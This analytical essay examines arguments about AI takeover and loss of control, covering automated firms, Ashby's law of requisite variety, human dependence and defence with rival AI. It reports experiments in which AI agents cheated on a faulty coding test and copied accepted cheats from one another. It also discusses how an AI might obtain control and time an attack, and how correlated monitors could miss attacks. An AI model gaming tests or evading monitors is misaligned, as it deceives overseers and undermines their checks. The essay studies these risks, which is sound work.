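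### Automated firms and copied agents

Patel expects automated firms to win by ordinary competition because software can do things that employees cannot. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes an earlier essay in which he says that people pay too much attention to how smart each AI will be. He thinks the larger advantage is that AI systems are digital, so a firm can copy and merge them. An automated company could run a copy of its best manager in every branch, while a human manager can work in only one office.

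A commenter on Patel's later essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could work together in ways that people could not prevent. Such a group would resemble a single powerful agent much more than a market. How predictable it would be depends partly on whether the copies keep behaving like the original once they start to influence one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the automated tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to cheat by tailoring their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

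In one experiment, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic system marked code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer instead rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated, probably in part because the record showed them how.

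Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network he planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours. In other experiments, however, he controlled what agents saw in the shared records, and the effect was larger.

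The cheating spread because agents copied one another, without any agent planning it, but it was not inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds. In another experiment, a warning worked much less well if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary use.

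### Changing the rules

Unlike the molecules in a storm, the participants in a market can discuss where it is heading and pass laws to change its course. In 1847 John Fielden, a British member of parliament who owned cotton mills, got Parliament to pass a law that limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. A mill owner who shortened the working day on his own risked losing business to rivals, but the law applied to them too. The automation tax in the two-firm example would work the same way.

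Fielden's law did not apply to foreign mills, however, and AI companies also compete across borders. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so stricter countries loosen theirs. Governments would then need a treaty, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason to act early: voters and workers may have less power to demand such rules once the economy no longer needs them.

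People could therefore lose control of their future without any AI gaining it. In a sufficiently competitive market, changing the aims of one firm or one AI may alter the outcome very little. This is a reason to doubt that a single superintelligent mind would control everything, but it does not make the future safer. People could, at least in principle, switch off a single dangerous AI, but if they shut down one automated company in Critch's production web, its competitors would take over its customers.

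## Defeating people compared with controlling nature

Nobody can steer a hurricane, stop bacteria from evolving or direct a whole economy in detail. Defenders of the dominance argument reply that an AI would not have to do any of these things to dominate people, because it would only have to do better than people, who can't do them either.

The reply rests on four premises:

1. To win a conflict, a side has to do better than its opponent, but it does not have to control everything that affects the result.
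2. Natural limits on prediction and control restrict people at least as much as they restrict an AI.
3. People are easier to defeat than nature is to control.
4. An AI could obtain the resources it needs to defeat people, and could manage without them afterwards.

If all four are true, the examples from nature count against SUFFICIENCY but leave DECISIVENESS untouched.

### What a relative advantage is worth

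The first premise holds for most contests, as the rival weather forecasts before the Normandy landings illustrated. But defeating people would not give an AI everything it needed, though that would be little comfort to the people it had defeated. Storms would still bring down the power lines to its data centres, and an AI that could outwit every general might be worse than an electrician at repairing the lines.

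The second premise is less secure, because the same natural force can affect the two sides very differently. A severe solar storm could damage power grids, which a data centre needs more than a farming village does. A pathogen infects people but not computers, although it would also kill the power station staff on whom the computers depend. An attacker cannot cause a solar storm but could release a pathogen, even without being able to control it afterwards.

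### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The third premise is that harm is easier than control. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. He treats control as a game in which a disturbance determines the row of a table, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In the simplest version, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, every disturbance leads to a different outcome.

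Here is a small example with four disturbances and two responses.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x |
| 2 | x | w |
| 3 | y | z |
| 4 | z | y |

To produce outcome w, a regulator can respond to disturbance 1 with A and disturbance 2 with B. It cannot produce w after disturbance 3 or 4. The best it can do is limit the results to two outcomes, such as w and y.

In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes, so twelve disturbances and four responses leave at least three. If the regulator wants one particular outcome, each response can produce it for at most one disturbance, so four responses protect against at most four of the twelve. An attacker can succeed with any of the other eight. To be safe against all twelve, the regulator needs at least twelve responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety"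 means the number of different possibilities.

The regulator also has to find out which disturbance it faces. In an exercise Ashby set his readers, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing what each one does takes a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each receive 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, or 576,000 bits a day in total. The general therefore learns at most about 6 percent of what the enemy is doing, and a cleverer general with the same signallers would learn no more.

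Ashby concluded from this law that Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was that of one man, even though people said his control was total. An AI that ran in thousands of copies, each reading reports and giving orders, would be much less restricted. This is a reason to think that an AI could govern people more closely than any human ruler has, though more because of its capacity to communicate than because of better reasoning.

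### Where the law's assumptions fail

One response often deals with many disturbances. A cyclone shelter protects a family whichever direction the storm comes from. Ashby allowed for this. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). With twelve disturbances, four responses and k = 3, the minimum is one, so four responses might be enough. Several different outcomes may also be acceptable. A town, for example, may only need the water to stay below the doorsteps.

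According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), the result also depends heavily on how one counts disturbances, and real applications of the law are valid only if the assumed way of counting holds. For example, nobody has an agreed list of the ways to attack a city. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) adds that the law ignores scale. A microscopic change in the surroundings may need no response, while a large enough force may overwhelm every available response, as an asteroid would overwhelm a village however many emergency plans it had.

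In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) goes further and calls requisite variety "a limited tautology" instead of a general law. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and concerns only how one can arrange a table. The law explains why a defender may need many more options than an attacker, but we can't use it to work out how large the difference is in any real conflict.

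The advantage also depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that only wanted to cause a blackout would need one unprotected weakness, but one that wanted factories to keep running under its orders would be the regulator, and every strike, escape or act of sabotage would be a disturbance it had to counter.

Killing everyone is also closer to control than to ordinary damage, because the attacker has to deal with every group of survivors. If a disease infected every human and killed 99.8 percent of them, the rate at which the original myxoma virus killed infected rabbits, about 16 million people would still be alive. They might be too scattered or too short of food to recover, but the attacker could not count on that. The third premise is therefore stronger for mass death and disruption than for extinction and lasting rule.

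### Catastrophe without superior intelligence

Limits on control do not limit damage to the same extent. An AI that could never run a country might still be able to wreck its hospitals. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply Ashby's law to this possibility. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things:

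- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They must have a working loop of observing, deciding and acting.
- They must have enough variety to deal with disturbances.
- The parts of their organisation must pursue compatible goals.

If any of these fails badly enough, people lose control, even if no AI gains it. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence could cause this.

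They also distinguish the variety a system has from the variety it uses. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that keeps it below full power, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is. A government may own enough vaccine for everyone and still lose control of an epidemic because its rules delay delivery. But their definition is very broad. Under it, a company that loses its customer records after a software fault has lost some control, so it also matters how much people lost and whether they can get it back.

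Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a superintelligent AI extremely unlikely, but they agree that less capable systems could kill millions, for example if one had a role in launching nuclear weapons. They think a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm. If the system had been able to launch missiles automatically, it could have started a nuclear war without outwitting anyone, even though it had little or no intelligence. Keeping an AI less intelligent than people therefore doesn't make it safe if it has access to something sufficiently dangerous.

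### Whether AI would need people

The fourth premise holds only if an AI could manage without the people it has defeated, which Richards and colleagues doubt. People mine the metals, build the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables that AI systems run on. Richards and colleagues compare this dependence to people's dependence on plants for oxygen. They think mutual benefit is far more likely than conflict, because a superintelligence would presumably recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity.

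They acknowledge an exception, which is that if mining, shipping, energy, chip-making and construction were all automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. They expect this automation to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software, which can be copied almost instantly. Each major step would also give people a chance to intervene.

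The comparison with plants is only partly reassuring. People need oxygen and food from plants, but Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. People keep the plants they find useful, mostly in fields, and clear many of the others. An AI that needed human labour might likewise protect chip engineers and power-station staff without caring what happened to everyone else. People could also survive in comfort but have no say over their future, which would still be disempowerment.

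Dependence can also end without conflict. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, when farms and armies could not do without them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work, it had about 3 million. An AI that could plan ahead would have a reason to cooperate while it needed people, so its good behaviour during that period would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them.

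None of this shows that a conflict would follow. For an AI with other sources of energy and materials, avoiding people might take less effort than fighting them, and greater ability would make both easier. But a party with no interest in people can still harm them badly. Loggers who clear a forest harm the animals that live there, usually without having anything against them.

### Control that people hand over

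The fourth premise also requires an AI to get resources. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay that represents only its individual authors' views, argues that a capable AI would get control of important systems without having to seize anything, because people would hand it over to an AI that did the work better. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent.

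The argument runs as follows:

1. People connect the best AI they can get to anything that makes money, saves lives or speeds up research.
2. The first AI able to threaten humanity will probably be the best one available at the time.
3. It will therefore probably be running much of the economy and infrastructure already.
4. Removing it will be costly, and people will not agree in time that they have to.

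The essay uses the example of two imaginary investment firms with equally good trading AIs to show why caution would not last. One firm studies its AI's recommendations before acting on them, and the other follows them blindly. Once such systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much more often.

Competition can punish firms for carelessness as well as for caution, at least when mistakes are immediate and the firm itself pays for them. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The firm lost roughly $440 million and soon had to accept a takeover. Competition offers much less protection against an AI that performs well for years and causes harm later, or that harms someone other than its owner.

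The fourth step is about shutting a system down. MIRI illustrates the difficulty with a hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Going back to the old methods would let 100 people die each week. MIRI also recalls that after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's power for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. MIRI concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a real option.

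That goes too far, because governments have shut down valuable systems. The United States closed its airspace within hours of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and in early 2020 many countries closed much of their economies to slow COVID-19. But in both cases people were already dying, and nearly everyone agreed that the danger was real. The essay's argument is much stronger for a danger that experts still dispute, especially if waiting for proof would give the AI time to prepare.

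Richards and colleagues see each step towards automation as a chance to intervene, while MIRI's essay predicts that people will pass up each chance because the next step benefits them. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence in a similar way without a seizure of power, but MIRI's essay adds that a system with harmful goals could exploit the position people had given it. Such a system would need far less intelligence to take control than one starting from nothing.

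### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about keeping AI out of such a position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it. They argue that people became powerful through their tools and can use AI as another tool. People can also limit what an AI system has access to, monitor it and build in ways to stop it.

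*Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram that contrasts two views of how people might lose control. In the view that the diagram's creators reject, a more capable system is almost automatically more powerful, so safety depends on controlling the superintelligence itself. In the view they hold, institutions, incentives and regulations determine how much power a capable system gets.

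The distinction is sound, and it matches the one between cognitive ability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor show that capability need not lead to power, but the two stay separate only as long as people effectively enforce limits on what AI systems can do. MIRI's essay describes commercial reasons for giving capable systems more power, and the models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network obtained much of their access themselves.

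Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about slow change has a similar weakness. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their thesis that a long causal chain separates a new AI capability from its effects on society. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. These delays slow honest users much more than attackers. A hospital may need years to install better defences against an attack that a criminal, or an AI acting on its own, could launch immediately. In May 2026, they acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow adoption, and said that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

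They made this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had broadly accepted their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. He thought those dangers justified unusually strong measures, such as banning the release of some models.

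Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such bans would not hold for long. AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and rival states can match the best systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences across society, an approach they call resilience. They support some testing before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so it remains largely a proposal.

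Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It also warns against slowing down work on defence while adversaries improve their means of attack. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that people moved on to brain work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what work would be left if machines replaced brains too. This is a serious problem for the idea that people will stay in charge by supervising AI, since supervision is also brain work.

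### Defence with rival AI

People could turn to the second-best AI for advice on defending themselves, as Lee suggests in Understanding AI. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how fast rivals catch up, that AI would be only months behind the best one, but attackers would also soon have good systems of their own.

A lead of a few months becomes more dangerous as AI speeds up AI research, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose the second-best AI is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the best system is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the best system is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times. Lee similarly concedes that he might find a takeover plausible if an AI really could master DNA in a week, because it could then gain a large enough head start. An AI could also choose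 when to attack, and would have a reason to attack before its rivals caught up.

Defenders have advantages too. A software company can use an AI to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and a single update can fix a flaw for every customer who installs it. Defenders can also give their AI access to records and machines that an attacker would have to break into. They lose much of this advantage if customers don't install the update, or if checking the AI's advice takes longer than the attack.

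Even a strong defence can fail against repeated attempts. If it has a 99 percent chance of blocking each attack, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If it has a 99.9 percent chance, the attacker's chance is still nearly 10 percent. However, failed attempts can alert the defenders, who may catch an AI before it can make 100 attempts.

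An adviser that is nearly as capable as the attacker may still be unreliable. Suppose one AI monitor misses 10 percent of attacks. Three monitors that make independent mistakes would all miss only one attack in a thousand. Copies of the same model might all miss the same one in ten, no matter how many are run. Different companies' models could share faults too, because they learn from much of the same text, often through similar methods. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted often cheated too, so a monitor that reads a misbehaving AI's work might copy the misbehavior instead of reporting it.
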